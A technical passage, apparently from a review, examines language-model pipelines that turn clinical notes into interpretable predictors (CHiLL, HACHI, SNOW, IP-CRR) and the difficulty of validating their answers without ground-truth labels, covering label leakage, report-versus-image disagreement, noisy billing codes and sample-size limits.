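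The question listed for pleural thickening may be only a misprint in the table, and the feature itself may be fine. But if Flan-T5 received that question, the model had two identical columns, one of them misnamed, and anyone who read the coefficient for pleural thickening was reading the one for tumors. The paper doesn't include enough information to tell which happened. Comparing the two columns of values would show it, because the same prompt should produce the same number for every report. Training the linear model wouldn't reveal the mistake, since the model never uses the names.

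The list also falls short of its stated total of 105 features. It has 102 entries, but four are repeats, which leaves 98 differently named features. Anyone rebuilding the model from the published questions would have to guess at the rest.

### How HACHI's agent searches for questions

CHiLL's radiologist wrote the questions in advance, and the published experiments didn't include revising them. Revision is central to HACHI, which Feng and colleagues developed mainly at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). HACHI's search simplifies BC-LLM, an earlier method by five of the same researchers in which a language model proposes and tests questions without human feedback. The simplified search runs two to three times as fast, so that the team gets results while it still remembers its requests.

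The agent first writes $k$ questions from phrases in the notes that are associated with the outcome, and then tries to replace them one at a time. To replace question $j$, it fits a model on the other $k-1$ questions and calculates what that model gets wrong for each patient $i$:

$$r_i = y_i - p_i^{(-j)}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 if not, and $p_i^{(-j)}$ is the probability predicted without question $j$. Suppose four questions give a child a 20% chance of brain injury, and the child turns out to have one. The error $r_i$ is 0.8. If the notes on many such children mention vomiting, vomiting will rank high among the phrases that predict the errors, and the language model may propose a question about it. It writes at least six candidates and answers each of them for every patient. The agent then keeps the candidate $c$ that gives the best AUROC on patients it didn't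 train on, provided that this beats the old question:

$$c^* = \arg\max_c \; \text{AUROC}\big(Q_{-j} \cup \{c\}\big)$$

$Q_{-j}$ stands for the other questions. The agent made ten such attempts in each run, so it considered replacing every question at least once.

In the preprint, Feng and colleagues also print the prompts from the first round on brain injury. There they rule out several kinds of question, including those that join two unrelated conditions with "or", those that are almost always answered yes, and those likely to agree more than 95% of the time with a question already in the model. They give "difficulty" as an example of vagueness because it could be financial or physical. The prompt for answering the questions specifies a probability from 0 to 1, although Feng and colleagues describe the answers as yes or no.

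The search selects questions only by how well their answers predict the outcome, so a question that restates the target, or one that captures when staff become worried, should do very well. Both kinds did very well in the first round.

### Four rounds on brain injury

The team for this task consisted of a pediatric emergency clinician, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists. They began with 400 children who had a traumatic brain injury and 400 who didn't, from emergency departments at the Oakland and Mission Bay campuses. The model was meant to help decide which children need a CT scan, so the team tried to include only notes written before the scan.

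| Round | Main change before the round | Questions in the model, with coefficients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Loss of consciousness (2.70), brain bleed (1.74), neurological event (1.58), note mentions a Glasgow Coma Scale score (1.23), seizure-free (1.10) | 0.92; 0.88 after data cleaning |
| 2 | Removed children with known results; required questions about the patient | Loss of consciousness (3.46), normal Glasgow score and age 2 or over (1.50), seizures (1.04), altered mental status (0.82), normal cranial nerves (−0.65) | 0.90 |
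| 3 | Required coefficients to have the expected sign | Loss of consciousness (4.34), history of mild brain injury (1.41), swelling at the back of the head (1.21), vision changes (1.07), intact memory (−0.53) | 0.90 |
| 4 | Gave both campuses equal weight | Loss of consciousness (1.58) and, with the smaller coefficients listed earlier, altered mental status, headache, head trauma and normal gait | 0.91 |

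The first model's AUROC of 0.92 surprised the team, who then noticed "brain bleed" among its features. Doctors usually learn of bleeding in the brain from the CT scan, so the model was using the result of the scan it was supposed to help order. The team found that half of the affected children had come from another emergency department, where staff had already scanned or diagnosed them. Others had scan results in notes time-stamped before the scan order, because of how the hospital's staff wrote notes. Removing all these children left 304 cases, and the same model scored 0.88 on the cleaned data. The team also found a problem with the question about the Glasgow score, and from then on required questions of the form "Does the note mention the patient having…".

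That wording excludes questions about the note itself, but the answers still depend on what staff write down. For the final model's question about a normal gait, the answer was yes for 56% of children. A no could mean that the child walked unsteadily, that nobody recorded how the child walked, or that the child was too young to walk.

In the second round, the question about a normal Glasgow score had a coefficient of 1.50, so a yes multiplied the odds of a brain injury by about 4.5. A clinician would have expected a normal score to lower the risk. A yes also required the child to be at least two years old, so a no could mean a low score, a missing score or a child under two. Feng and colleagues don't explain the positive sign, but staff may have recorded a normal score mainly for children they were worried about. "Seizure-free" had raised the risk in the first round, perhaps for the same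 reason.

The data scientists then required each candidate question to improve the AUROC and to have a coefficient whose sign matched the language model's prediction of whether the finding raises or lowers risk. The AUROC stayed at 0.90. However, the rule can remove a "wrong" sign without revealing what caused it. In the pneumonia project that Caruana and colleagues described, the "wrong" sign on asthma led the team to discover that asthmatics were going straight to intensive care. A search with this rule would have rejected the asthma question, and the team might never have looked. The language model could also be wrong about which sign to expect in an unusual group of patients.

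Before the last round, the team calculated the AUROC separately for each campus and found 0.93 at Oakland but only 0.71 at Mission Bay. The data included three times as many children from Oakland, a trauma center that receives more serious and more carefully selected cases. Loss of consciousness distinguished injured from uninjured children well at Oakland but not at Mission Bay. After the team gave both campuses equal weight, the coefficient for loss of consciousness fell from 4.34 to 1.58, and the AUROC at Mission Bay rose to 0.86. That last figure was 0.80 in the preprint, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

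The "head trauma" question in the final model identifies a real group of patients, even though it seems to break the rule against questions with the same answer for nearly everyone. The answer was yes for 95% of children. When the team read the answers, they found that the other 5% were children with a suspected but unwitnessed injury and no reliable history, such as an abandoned child. The question hardly affects the prediction, because its coefficient is only 0.08.

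The AUROC barely changed after the second round, but the share of uninjured children that the models correctly cleared rose more. Feng and colleagues report that this share was 48% for the first model, then 62%, 75% and 81%, with the cut-off set so that each model caught about 91% of injuries. The interval for the last figure runs from 55% to 88%, so the trend is encouraging but uncertain. In the published article, an unrevised list of risk factors cleared 64% with a similar cut-off. PECARN, the standard rule, caught 94% of injuries and cleared 56% of uninjured children.

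### Three rounds on kidney injury

The second team, whose clinician was an anesthesiologist, used anesthesia notes from before general surgery to predict acute kidney injury in the week after. Its dataset included 800 patients with a kidney injury and 800 without.

The first ten questions were all about the patient's condition, such as diabetes, swelling and a fast heart rate, and the model's AUROC was only 0.60. The clinical team pointed out that the type of operation often matters more than the patient's condition. The agent had ignored the type of operation because the default prompts mentioned only patient characteristics. The team rewrote the prompts to cover surgery as well, and the anesthesiologist suggested examples, such as how long the operation would take and whether the patient was coming from intensive care. The next model included questions about exploratory abdominal surgery,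 high-risk surgery and minimally invasive surgery, and its AUROC was 0.70.

The team's remaining worry was that clinicians would answer some of the questions differently for the same patient. For the third round, they required each question to include examples:

| Earlier question | Question in the third round |
|---|---|
| Tachycardia | Tachycardia, e.g., heart rate above 100 or palpitations |
| High-risk surgery | Major or high-risk surgery, e.g., major abdominal surgery or expected blood loss over 500 mL |
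| Heart disease | Heart failure, e.g., reduced pumping capacity or earlier flare-ups |
| Chronic kidney disease | Chronic kidney disease, e.g., a history of it or elevated creatinine |

These questions are easier to answer consistently, and a nurse with a chart could apply the figure for blood loss. But some of the examples widen the feature beyond its name. For example, a person can feel palpitations with a normal heart rate, and creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, can be high for reasons other than chronic disease.

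In the creatinine example, the feature also overlaps with the target. A patient counts as having a kidney injury if creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times its earlier level within a week. A patient who starts at 0.8 needs a rise of 38% to meet the first criterion, while one who starts at 2.0 needs only 15%. So part of the coefficient for chronic kidney disease, the largest in the model at 1.05, could come from how the outcome is defined.

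The third model scored 0.73. Feng and colleagues suggest that more precise questions raised the score by making the answers less variable. The evidence for this is thin, because the third round also added medications to the prompts, and the second and third models scored 0.77 and 0.76 on patients from a later period. The better argument for the more precise wording is that clinicians can apply it. Even the final model is of modest use for ruling patients out. With a cut-off that catches 92% of kidney injuries, it correctly clears only 31% of the patients who won't have one.

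### How much of the gain came from the experts

HACHI's results allow a rough comparison between a one-off list of risk factors, an agent with default prompts and an agent guided by a clinical team. The published article reports an AUROC of 0.85 on brain injury for the list from OpenEvidence. The preprint reported 0.88 for a list that also included factors once considered for PECARN.

| Source of the questions | Brain injury | Kidney injury | Kidney injury, later patients |
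|---|---|---|---|
| One-off list | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Agent, first round | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Agent, after the team's feedback | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The agent outperformed the list on brain injury before anyone gave it feedback, but it did much worse than the list on kidney injury until the team told it to consider the operation. That instruction produced the largest single improvement in either study. However, it corrected an omission in prompts that people had written, and a better default prompt might have made it unnecessary.

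The comparison can't isolate the experts' contribution, because Feng and colleagues didn't run the agent for the same number of rounds without feedback. Some of the improvement might have come from further searching alone. The team's web interface also displayed results on held-out patients between rounds, and the team chose its next changes after seeing them, so the brain injury scores may be slightly optimistic. The later kidney patients are a cleaner test, and on them the final model beat the list by 0.09.

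The article's main text doesn't report how often the answers were correct. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT models extracted medical information accurately, and they write that clearer questions made the answers much more consistent, but they give no figure for this in the main text. The closest check is a comparison using the Kheterpal index, an existing kidney-risk score, which reached 0.65 to 0.66 when a language model extracted its inputs from the notes and 0.64 when they came from structured hospital data. The similar scores suggest that the extraction wasn't badly wrong overall, but they don't test HACHI's own questions. The team could also read individual answers in the interface, which put patients with wrong predictions first. This is an efficient way to find errors that affect predictions, but it is less likely to reveal a wrong answer that happens to push the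 prediction in the right direction.

### SNOW: features from agents alone

SNOW (Scalable Note-to-Outcome Workflow), a system from Stanford, goes further than HACHI by leaving the choice of features to language-model agents. Separate agents propose features, extract them from the notes, validate them, clean up the values and combine them into summaries. Its main test was predicting which of 147 men with prostate cancer would have a recurrence within five years.

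The features come mostly from biopsy reports. For each of 14 regions of the prostate, SNOW records whether there is cancer, how much of the sample it fills and its Gleason score, which grades how abnormal the tissue looks. It then calculates summaries, such as the highest score in any region and whether both sides have cancer. Few of the features are yes/no questions, but each has a written definition in plain language, so they raise the same issues.

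SNOW's developers compared it with two other methods that draw on clinicians' expertise. In the manual method, experts defined the features and extracted them by hand from every patient's notes. In the clinician-guided method, a language model extracted the features, using the experts' definitions as detailed instructions. In an early version of the work, structured data alone gave an AUROC of 0.691. Each set of features was then added separately, which raised the AUROC to 0.732 with the clinician-guided features, 0.761 with SNOW's and 0.771 with the manual ones. A later version gives 0.767 for SNOW and 0.762 for the manual features. SNOW needed five hours of a clinician's time, about 1/48 of the time the manual method took.

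These differences are much too small to rank the methods, because only 11 of the 147 patients had a recurrence. The developers report a spread of about 0.04 for SNOW, but that measures how the score changed when they divided the same patients in 50 different ways. For a new sample with 11 recurrences, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.09. The order of SNOW and the manual features also reversed between the two versions. Given these results, SNOW could be as good as the experts, or noticeably better or worse.

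Some of SNOW's written definitions don't match the features they are meant to describe. The early version includes a feature for intraductal carcinoma, a sign of aggressive disease, that is recorded as 1 if the phrase appears in any region's description. Taken literally, "no intraductal carcinoma" would also produce a 1. Another feature is the total number of biopsy cores, but its instruction says to count the regions sampled, which gives a different number whenever a doctor takes two cores from one region. This is the same kind of mismatch as pleural thickening in CHiLL. An agent that extracts the features may well interpret both instructions sensibly, but a reader of the model would rely on the written definitions.

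SNOW also involved experts, since its developers modelled the workflow on the manual process and a clinician supervised the run. Still, agents clearly can produce a reasonable list of features for a disease like prostate cancer, where pathologists already report standard grades and percentages. HACHI's first kidney model also found several known risk factors without help. Suggesting plausible features was the main job of CHiLL's radiologist, and it is probably the part of the expert's work that current models can most easily take over.

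The HACHI clinicians' most valuable corrections came from knowing things that aren't in a medical textbook. Some children arrive with a scan already done, notes can contain results earlier than their time stamps suggest, and Oakland and Mission Bay see different patients. The search would not have flagged the leaked scan results, because they improved its score. SNOW's developers also ran it, without adjusting it to the task, on 2,084 heart failure patients from MIMIC-IV, where it predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.851. That is a good score, but it doesn't rule out leakage, since HACHI's first brain injury model scored 0.92 while one of its five questions was picking up the leaked scan results.

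## Why the answers have no ground-truth labels

Target labels usually exist before a modeling project begins, or a program such as the CheXpert labeller can produce them in bulk. But when a radiologist thinks of a new question, such as whether the patient has a third mogul sign, nobody has answered it for any past report.

McInerney and colleagues call their radiologist's features "novel predictors" and say they therefore had no reference features to compare them with. The method is least useful for the features that are easiest to check, because those already have recorded answers. If the database had a column for the third mogul sign, a developer could use that column and wouldn't need a model to answer the question.

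A radiologist with unlimited time could fill in the missing column, but would first have to decide what the answers should be true of.

### The patient, the image and the report

The question "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" could be about the patient's heart, the X-ray or the text of the report. A fair test of the answering model checks its answers against the report, but the expert who wrote the question and the clinician who later reads its coefficient are probably both thinking of the patient.

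Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, measured how far the image and the report differ, using 500 of the CheXpert studies. Five radiologists had looked at each X-ray, without the report or the patient's history, and voted on each condition. Another radiologist had read only the report's "Impression", a short summary of the main findings, without seeing the image. Jain and colleagues treated a condition that the Impression didn't mention as negative. They compared the two sets of labels using Cohen's kappa,

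$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of studies on which the labels agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The lower figure in each range assumes that every "uncertain" report label was wrong, and the higher figure that every one was right.

| Condition | Positive on the image, of 500 | Kappa, report against image |
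|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 261 | 0.74 |
| Pleural effusion | 104 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Edema | 78 | 0.34 to 0.49 |
| Atelectasis | 153 | −0.01 to 0.46 |
| Lung opacity | 264 | 0.40 to 0.41 |
| Enlarged heart | 151 | 0.29 to 0.34 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 253 | −0.05 to 0.10 |

The image readers saw an enlarged heart in 151 studies, and the report label was negative in 101 of them. Judging from the published scores, the two sets of labels agreed on at most about 77% of studies. Chance alone would produce 65% agreement, so kappa is only 0.34.

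Some of this disagreement comes from how the labelling worked. The report reader was told to mark only the most specific condition and leave broader ones blank, which probably explains much of the low figure for an enlarged cardiomediastinum. In other cases, the writer had mentioned the heart in the "Findings" section, which the report reader never saw. Some of the disagreement also arises because radiologists in intensive care, where patients have one X-ray after another, often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something important has changed.

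A report can also contain information that the image lacks. In 49 studies, the report label for edema was positive and the image label was negative. One of those reports described "decreased pulmonary edema", so its writer knew about an earlier X-ray that the image readers hadn't seen. The writer may well have been closer to the truth about the patient, so it would be a mistake to treat the image as the ground truth for the report.

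*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) also describes disagreement in both directions between report labels and image readers. In a set of 1,000 X-ray studies, most with at least one reported finding, 24% had a report labelled normal although the image readers had marked an abnormality, and another 20% had a report labelled abnormal although the image readers found nothing.

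Neither source establishes what condition the patient has. How large a heart looks on an X-ray depends partly on the patient's position, and an ultrasound scan might give a different answer. An answering model that read every Impression perfectly would still have missed two thirds of the enlarged hearts in the 500 studies when scored against the images. An accuracy figure means little unless it is reported with whether the labels represent the Impression, the image or the patient's actual condition.

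### A report that never mentions the heart

Jain and colleagues discuss an intensive-care report that describes a faint opacity at the base of the left lung and doesn't mention the heart. The expert question might be "Is the heart size normal?"

| What the answer should be true of | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| The patient | Probably no, but only another test could settle it |
| The image | No, by majority vote of five radiologists |
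| The report | Unknown |

If the answering model has to choose between yes and no, either answer is a guess. "No" would match the image, but only by luck, because nothing in the text supports it. "Yes" would be wrong about the image, even though it follows from the reasonable assumption that radiologists leave out what is normal.

The effect of the guess also depends on how the expert phrased the question. CHiLL's radiologist asked both whether the patient had an enlarged heart and whether the patient had a normal cardiac silhouette. A cautious model might answer no to both, since the report supports neither. In the first column, a 0 then covers normal hearts and hearts that nobody mentioned. In the second, it covers abnormal hearts and hearts that nobody mentioned. Someone who reads the coefficients has no way of knowing how many patients in either group have a heart that the report never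 described. (A model with both columns could partly work this out, because two noes would usually mean that the report doesn't mention the heart. That only helps when the expert happens to ask both questions.)

*IP-CRR* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2025) allows "unknown" as a third answer. Its system classifies chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR, but its questions come from the reports, not from an expert. A small language model extracted about 590,000 short facts, such as "moderate size hiatal hernia". The researchers grouped similar facts, kept one from each group and removed near-duplicates, which left 520. Flan-T5-large, a smaller version of CHiLL's answering model, then labeled each fact true, false or unknown for each report. A neural network picks the most informative question at each step, given the answers so far. The system stops when its confidence in the diagnosis reaches 85% or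 after 200 questions.

Ge and colleagues write that they would ideally have had radiologists answer the questions, but there were too many reports and questions for that. Asking 520 questions about each of the 186,823 reports in their data would require about 97 million answers. At ten seconds each, a radiologist working 2,000 hours a year would need about 135 years. The questions were based on facts from real reports, so they covered things that radiologists do write down, but even these had no stored answers.

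IP-CRR had an average precision (a score that summarizes precision across all cut-offs) of 0.892 for predicting an enlarged heart, compared with 0.791 for a concept bottleneck model and 0.964 for a fully fine-tuned BERT-type model. These scores can't show how much allowing "unknown" as a third answer helped, because the systems also differ in other ways. The scores measure the predicted diagnoses, not the 97 million answers. An "unknown" can be wrong, just as a yes or no can, for instance when the model overlooks a sentence about the heart.

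IP-CRR codes the answers as 1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 for unknown. Its neural network can learn any meaning for the 0, but a linear model would place "unknown" halfway between yes and no. That is often wrong, because what "unknown" implies depends on the radiologist's reporting habits. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) contrasts radiologists who describe every normal and abnormal finding with others who list only the key abnormalities. It would be odd for the first kind of radiologist not to mention nodules, but when the second kind doesn't mention them, there are probably none. The radiologists whose feedback shaped *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating X-ray reports, similarly found that "unmentioned" overlapped heavily with "negative" in MIMIC-CXR's labels. CLEAR therefore includes separate judgments of how likely each condition is to be present and whether the report mentions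 it.

In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) measured how often an unmentioned finding was actually present. Two radiologists reviewed X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, and the researchers counted a finding as present if either radiologist thought it at least probable.

| Finding | Present on the image but not in the report | Reports without a mention where the finding was present |
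|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 14 of 32 (44%) | 14 of 195 (7%) |
| Atelectasis | 21 of 55 (38%) | 21 of 213 (10%) |
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11%) | 16 of 81 (20%) |

Radiologists mentioned effusions much more reliably than enlarged hearts. But when a report didn't mention the finding, an effusion was still more likely to be present than an enlarged heart, because effusions were far more common in this sample. Reporting habits and how common a finding is both affect how likely it is to be present when a report doesn't mention it, so no single rule for "unknown" will suit every question or hospital. These rates are also higher than they would be under a majority vote, because a finding counted even if only one radiologist saw it.

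Kobayashi and colleagues treat unmentioned findings as unlabelled instead of negative, and correct for the expected share of hidden positives. The correction assumes that radiologists omit a given finding at random. For enlarged hearts, this assumption failed a statistical test because the omitted cases looked different from the reported ones. The correction didn't help there. If it is mainly intensive-care radiologists who leave out the heart, a feature for "heart not mentioned" will partly measure whether the patient was in intensive care.

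Some datasets merge these categories even after someone has separated them. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a labeller that distinguishes findings a report affirms, hedges, denies or doesn't mention. But when an image classifier gives a finding a high score, the task labels it an "omission" whether the report denies it or doesn't mention it. Of the 114 test items with that label, 58 were unmentioned findings and 56 were denials.

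Requiring an answer for every finding doesn't solve the problem either. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) describes models that fill in a checklist from an X-ray. When penalized for omissions, the models filled in every item but were no better at telling present findings from absent ones. On 149 images where a finding was truly absent, one penalized model marked it present 46% of the time, compared with 28% for a matching model without the penalty. These models read images, not text, but requiring an answering model to pick yes or no similarly encourages guessing.

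### Billing codes as stand-ins

For some questions, an existing record comes close to a reference label. Using MIMIC-III, McInerney and colleagues inserted the description of each of the ten most common ICD codes into the question "Does this mean the patient has …?" and scored Flan-T5's answers against the codes. The answers were well above chance, but less accurate than those of models trained specifically to assign codes. The researchers point out that the codes are noisy, so even a correct answer may disagree with them.

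There is good evidence that hospital codes can omit diagnoses recorded in the text. In *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020) note that nobody had systematically re-checked the codes in MIMIC-III. They used MedCAT, a program that finds medical terms and links them to codes, to read the lists of diagnoses in discharge summaries. Some diagnoses that the program found had no matching code in the hospital's data. A qualified coder and a doctoral student reviewed 1,580 of these cases and judged that in 88% the program was right, meaning the diagnosis was in the text and its code was missing.

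Searle and colleagues conclude that hospital coders had under-recorded the most common codes by up to 35%. This estimate is rough because it is based on a program's output and a check of at most ten cases per code. Unreliable codes are not unusual. The two audits of British hospitals that they cite found accuracy between 50% and 98%, and error rates between 1% and 46%.

Missing codes can make a perfect model look poor. Suppose the notes show that 100 of 1,000 patients have coronary artery disease, but coders recorded it for only 65 of them. A model that answers yes for exactly those 100 patients is correct every time, but its precision measured against the codes is only 65%. A worse model that answers yes only for the 65 coded patients would score 100%.

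A diagnosis code and the answer to an expert's question can disagree without either being wrong, because they use different definitions. Coding rules don't allow a coder to infer a condition from a test result or to record a diagnosis that the doctor calls "possible". A clinician might reasonably answer yes in both situations.

The text and the code may also cover different material. Searle and colleagues examined 4,000 codes for which the program had found no matching diagnosis. Only 22% had a term in the list of diagnoses that the program should have recognized. For most of the rest, the evidence was probably elsewhere in the record or the code was wrong. CHiLL reads only a limited part of a long record, so Flan-T5 may not have received the part that justified a code. For predicting death, the notes stop after 48 hours, while the codes cover the whole stay. A patient who developed kidney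 failure on the fifth day could have the code with no sign of it in the notes that Flan-T5 read.

Proxy labels can also perform misleadingly well as features when they overlap with the target. In one task, CHiLL predicted groups of diagnoses, using targets derived from ICD codes. For high blood pressure without a known cause, a model that used ten recorded codes as features had an AUROC of 0.996, and one that used Flan-T5's answers to the ten matching questions had 0.627. The recorded codes nearly contain the target here, so the gap is little evidence of how badly Flan-T5 read the notes.

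The bigger limitation is that a proxy exists only where someone has already recorded nearly the same information. McInerney and colleagues could score the ten questions about codes, but not the two custom ones, which had no matching codes. They acknowledge that a developer could skip the language model and use the recorded codes as features. For the X-ray questions, the CheXpert labeller could supply proxy labels for a few features, such as pleural effusion and consolidation, but not for a Shmoo sign. The labeller also makes mistakes. When CHiLL predicted edema for a report that the labeller had marked negative, the radiologist reviewed the case and judged CHiLL's prediction correct.

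Good agreement on proxies is weak evidence that a model will answer new questions correctly. Doctors name common diagnoses such as coronary artery disease outright, and a model that can find those may still miss a rare sign that a report describes in other words.

### Questions with more than one defensible answer

In the comparison of reports with images, agreement was highest for support devices. This isn't surprising, because a pacemaker is either there or not, but an effusion can be so small that radiologists disagree about whether to count it. Jain and colleagues partly blame such differences for 65 studies in which the report label for effusion was positive and the image label negative. One of these reports described a "possible small right pleural effusion", and a radiologist who reviewed the case called it borderline. Radiologists also differ in temperament, and according to *CLEAR*,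 more conservative ones may choose "uncertain" where the evidence suggests that a finding is likely.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines *rating indeterminacy*, which occurs when a rater could reasonably choose more than one answer. The paper is about language models that grade text for qualities such as fluency or toxicity, but the set-up is the same as for expert questions. A model and a person answer the same question about the same text, and the developer measures how often they agree. Usually each has to pick one option (a *forced choice*). With a *response set*, the rater instead marks every option that seems reasonable.

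Forcing a choice between yes and no can mislead. In an invented example, a radiologist answers the question about an enlarged heart for 100 reports. The answer is clearly yes for 20 and clearly no for 60. For the 20 borderline reports, the radiologist thinks either answer is defensible but has to choose, and picks no.

| | 20 clear yes | 60 clear no | 20 borderline | Agreement with forced choices | Defensible answers |
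|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 yes | 60 no | 20 yes | 80% | 100% |
| Model B | 10 yes, 10 no | 60 no | 20 no | 90% | 90% |

Model B agrees with the radiologist more often than Model A does, even though Model B misses half of the clearly enlarged hearts and Model A makes no indefensible errors. A developer who looked only at agreement would choose Model B.

The example depends on the radiologist and Model A having opposite habits in borderline cases. Guerdan and colleagues estimated such habits by asking models for both kinds of rating and calculating the chance that a model that chose the negative option would also accept the positive one. For the radiologist in the example, this chance is 20 out of 80, or 25%. For models rating the fluency of summaries, it ranged from about 10% to 53%, so there is no reason to expect an answering model to share an expert's habit.

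Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, selecting a model by forced-choice agreement sometimes led to one that performed up to 31% worse than the model selected by the researchers' own method. None of these tasks involved medical records. The existing datasets also lacked response sets from people, so the researchers simulated a range of plausible ones. The 31% is better read as a sign of how large the problem can get than as an estimate for X-ray reports.

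They mainly recommend stating how raters should handle unclear cases, for example by adding and defining a "maybe" option. "Maybe" applies when the report contains the information but the question doesn't settle the answer, as with a heart "at the upper limit of normal", while "unknown" applies when the report never mentions the heart. Where a precise rule isn't possible, they recommend collecting response sets. If forced choices already exist, it helps to collect both kinds of rating for a small subset, and 100 such items worked almost as well as response sets for every item. If only forced choices are available, they suggest comparing the distribution of several raters' answers with that of a model's repeated answers. One radiologist answering each question once doesn't provide enough data for this comparison.

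### Expensive or impossible?

One might object that cost is the only obstacle to getting reference labels. Searle and colleagues estimate that two coders could each re-code all 52,726 admissions in MIMIC-III in about 115 weeks, at a cost of about $316,000. That is a lot for one research group, but a hospital network could afford it. Checking also doesn't require a label for every document, since a sample can be enough to estimate an error rate.

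Experts could create ground-truth labels for many of these questions. For example, a radiologist can read a report and record whether it describes a pacemaker, clear lungs or Kerley B lines, or mark the answer "unknown". Nobody has done this for most of the questions, but the only obstacles are time and money. A radiologist could also label what the X-ray itself shows, as long as the hospital has kept the image.

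More money can't always produce labels for questions about the patient. If nobody measured a patient's heart with ultrasound in 2008, nobody can make that measurement now. "Is the condition life-threatening?" is even harder to label, because the records show who died, but a patient who survived may also have had a life-threatening condition that doctors treated in time. A panel of doctors could give useful opinions about the risk in each case, but those opinions would not be ground truth.

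The question "Is this patient normal?" is too vague to have a single right answer, so spending more money on labels wouldn't produce one. Asking ten radiologists instead of one would give a better picture of how opinions differ. If the expert rewrites the question to remove the ambiguity, the new question can have reference labels, but the old labels may not apply to it.

This last difficulty is greatest for systems that keep changing their questions. HACHI, for example, tries at least 60 candidate questions per run. With the 1,600 patients in its kidney study, each run produces at least 96,000 answers, most of them to questions the agent then discards. Labelling all of them would take far more effort than the search saves, so a team that wants reference labels has to wait until the wording is final and label only the questions that remain.

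## Checking answers against a small set of expert labels

Once the wording of a question is final, an expert can label a sample of documents, and the developer can compare those labels with the model's answers. McInerney and colleagues did this on a small scale for the X-ray questions, having their radiologist mark the features that applied to each of 50 test reports. They write that the lack of reference features limited direct evaluation.

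### The radiologist's 50 reports

Marking 105 features in each of 50 reports produced 5,250 yes/no labels. The researchers used these to score Flan-T5's probabilities by AUROC and its yes/no answers by F1. They plotted the distribution of scores across features but did not list individual scores or an average. They say the extraction worked "reasonably well" though "far from perfect", and report much higher AUROCs than for the billing codes. Some of that difference probably comes from errors in the codes.

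The radiologist marked only the features that applied, so an unmarked feature presumably counted as a no. This is quicker than answering 105 questions per report, but it makes omissions easy. A report that mentions a nasogastric tube should have marks for both "nasogastric tube" and "tube". If the radiologist marked only the more specific feature, Flan-T5's correct yes to the question about a tube would count as a false alarm.

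The AUROC plot leaves out every feature that had no positive report among the 50, because AUROC compares positive reports with negative ones. McInerney and colleagues don't state how many features this removed. F1 has a similar problem. Precision is undefined if the model never answers yes, and sensitivity is undefined if no report is positive. The caption mentions both omitting such features and setting scores to 0, and its wording doesn't make clear which the researchers did. The choice matters:

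| What happened in the 50 reports | Effect of omitting the feature | Effect of scoring it 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No positive reports, and the model never answered yes | Ignores 50 correct answers | Treats 50 correct answers as a failure |
| Some positive reports, but the model never answered yes | Hides a complete failure | Shows the failure |
| No positive reports, but the model answered yes at least once | Hides the false alarms | Shows them, however few there were |

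Features for rare signs, such as the Shmoo sign, are the most likely to drop out. Few databases label these signs, so a direct check would have been especially useful.

The same radiologist wrote the questions, labelled the reports and later judged whether the coefficients made sense. Having the author of a question label the answers is reasonable, because a faithful feature has to match what that person meant. But with only one reader, nobody can tell how many of Flan-T5's apparent errors were labelling mistakes, or whether another clinician would understand "abnormal high density" in the same way. If the radiologist had an unusually broad idea of a "hazy opacity", it would have affected both the labels and the judgement of the coefficient. A second radiologist could have labelled the same 50 reports with little extra work.

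### How much 50 reports can show

A sample of 50 is useful for common findings but much too small for rare ones. If 2% of reports describe a finding, a random sample of 50 contains one such report on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If all 105 features were this rare, about 38 would be missing from the AUROC plot.

A handful of positive reports doesn't help much. Suppose there are five, and the model answers yes for all of them. The observed sensitivity is 100%, but a model that finds only 48% of positives would also get all five right 2.5% of the time. That makes 48% the lower end of the exact 95% interval. In general, if the model finds all $n$ positives, the lower limit is

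$$L = 0.025^{1/n}$$

To estimate a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 percentage points, the usual formula gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 139$$

These are 139 *positive* reports, so the total number of reports depends on the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Expected positives in 50 reports | Chance of no positives | Lower limit for sensitivity if the model finds the expected number | Random reports needed for 139 positives |
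|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | almost 0 | 83% | 348 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5% | 48% | 1,390 |
| 2% | 1 | 36% | 2.5% | 6,950 |
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 78% | none | 27,800 |

Labelling 105 features with a prevalence of 2% in 6,950 reports would require about 730,000 judgements. At ten seconds each, that is about 2,000 hours, or a year of a radiologist's working time. Marking only the features that apply would be faster, but features rarer than 2% would need more reports.

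AUROC is just as unreliable when there are few positives. With one positive report among 50, AUROC depends only on where that report ranks, and a model that scored reports at random would have a 10% chance of reaching 0.9 or more. If all 105 features had a prevalence of 2%, about 39 would have exactly one positive report, and about four of those would reach 0.9 or more with random scores.

When a finding is rare, a model can score perfectly on a sample of 50 reports even if most of its yes answers on other reports are false alarms. If the model correctly answers no for all 49 negative reports, the lower limit for specificity is 93%. At a prevalence of 2%, that specificity would mean that only 22% of the yes answers are right, even if the model finds every true case.

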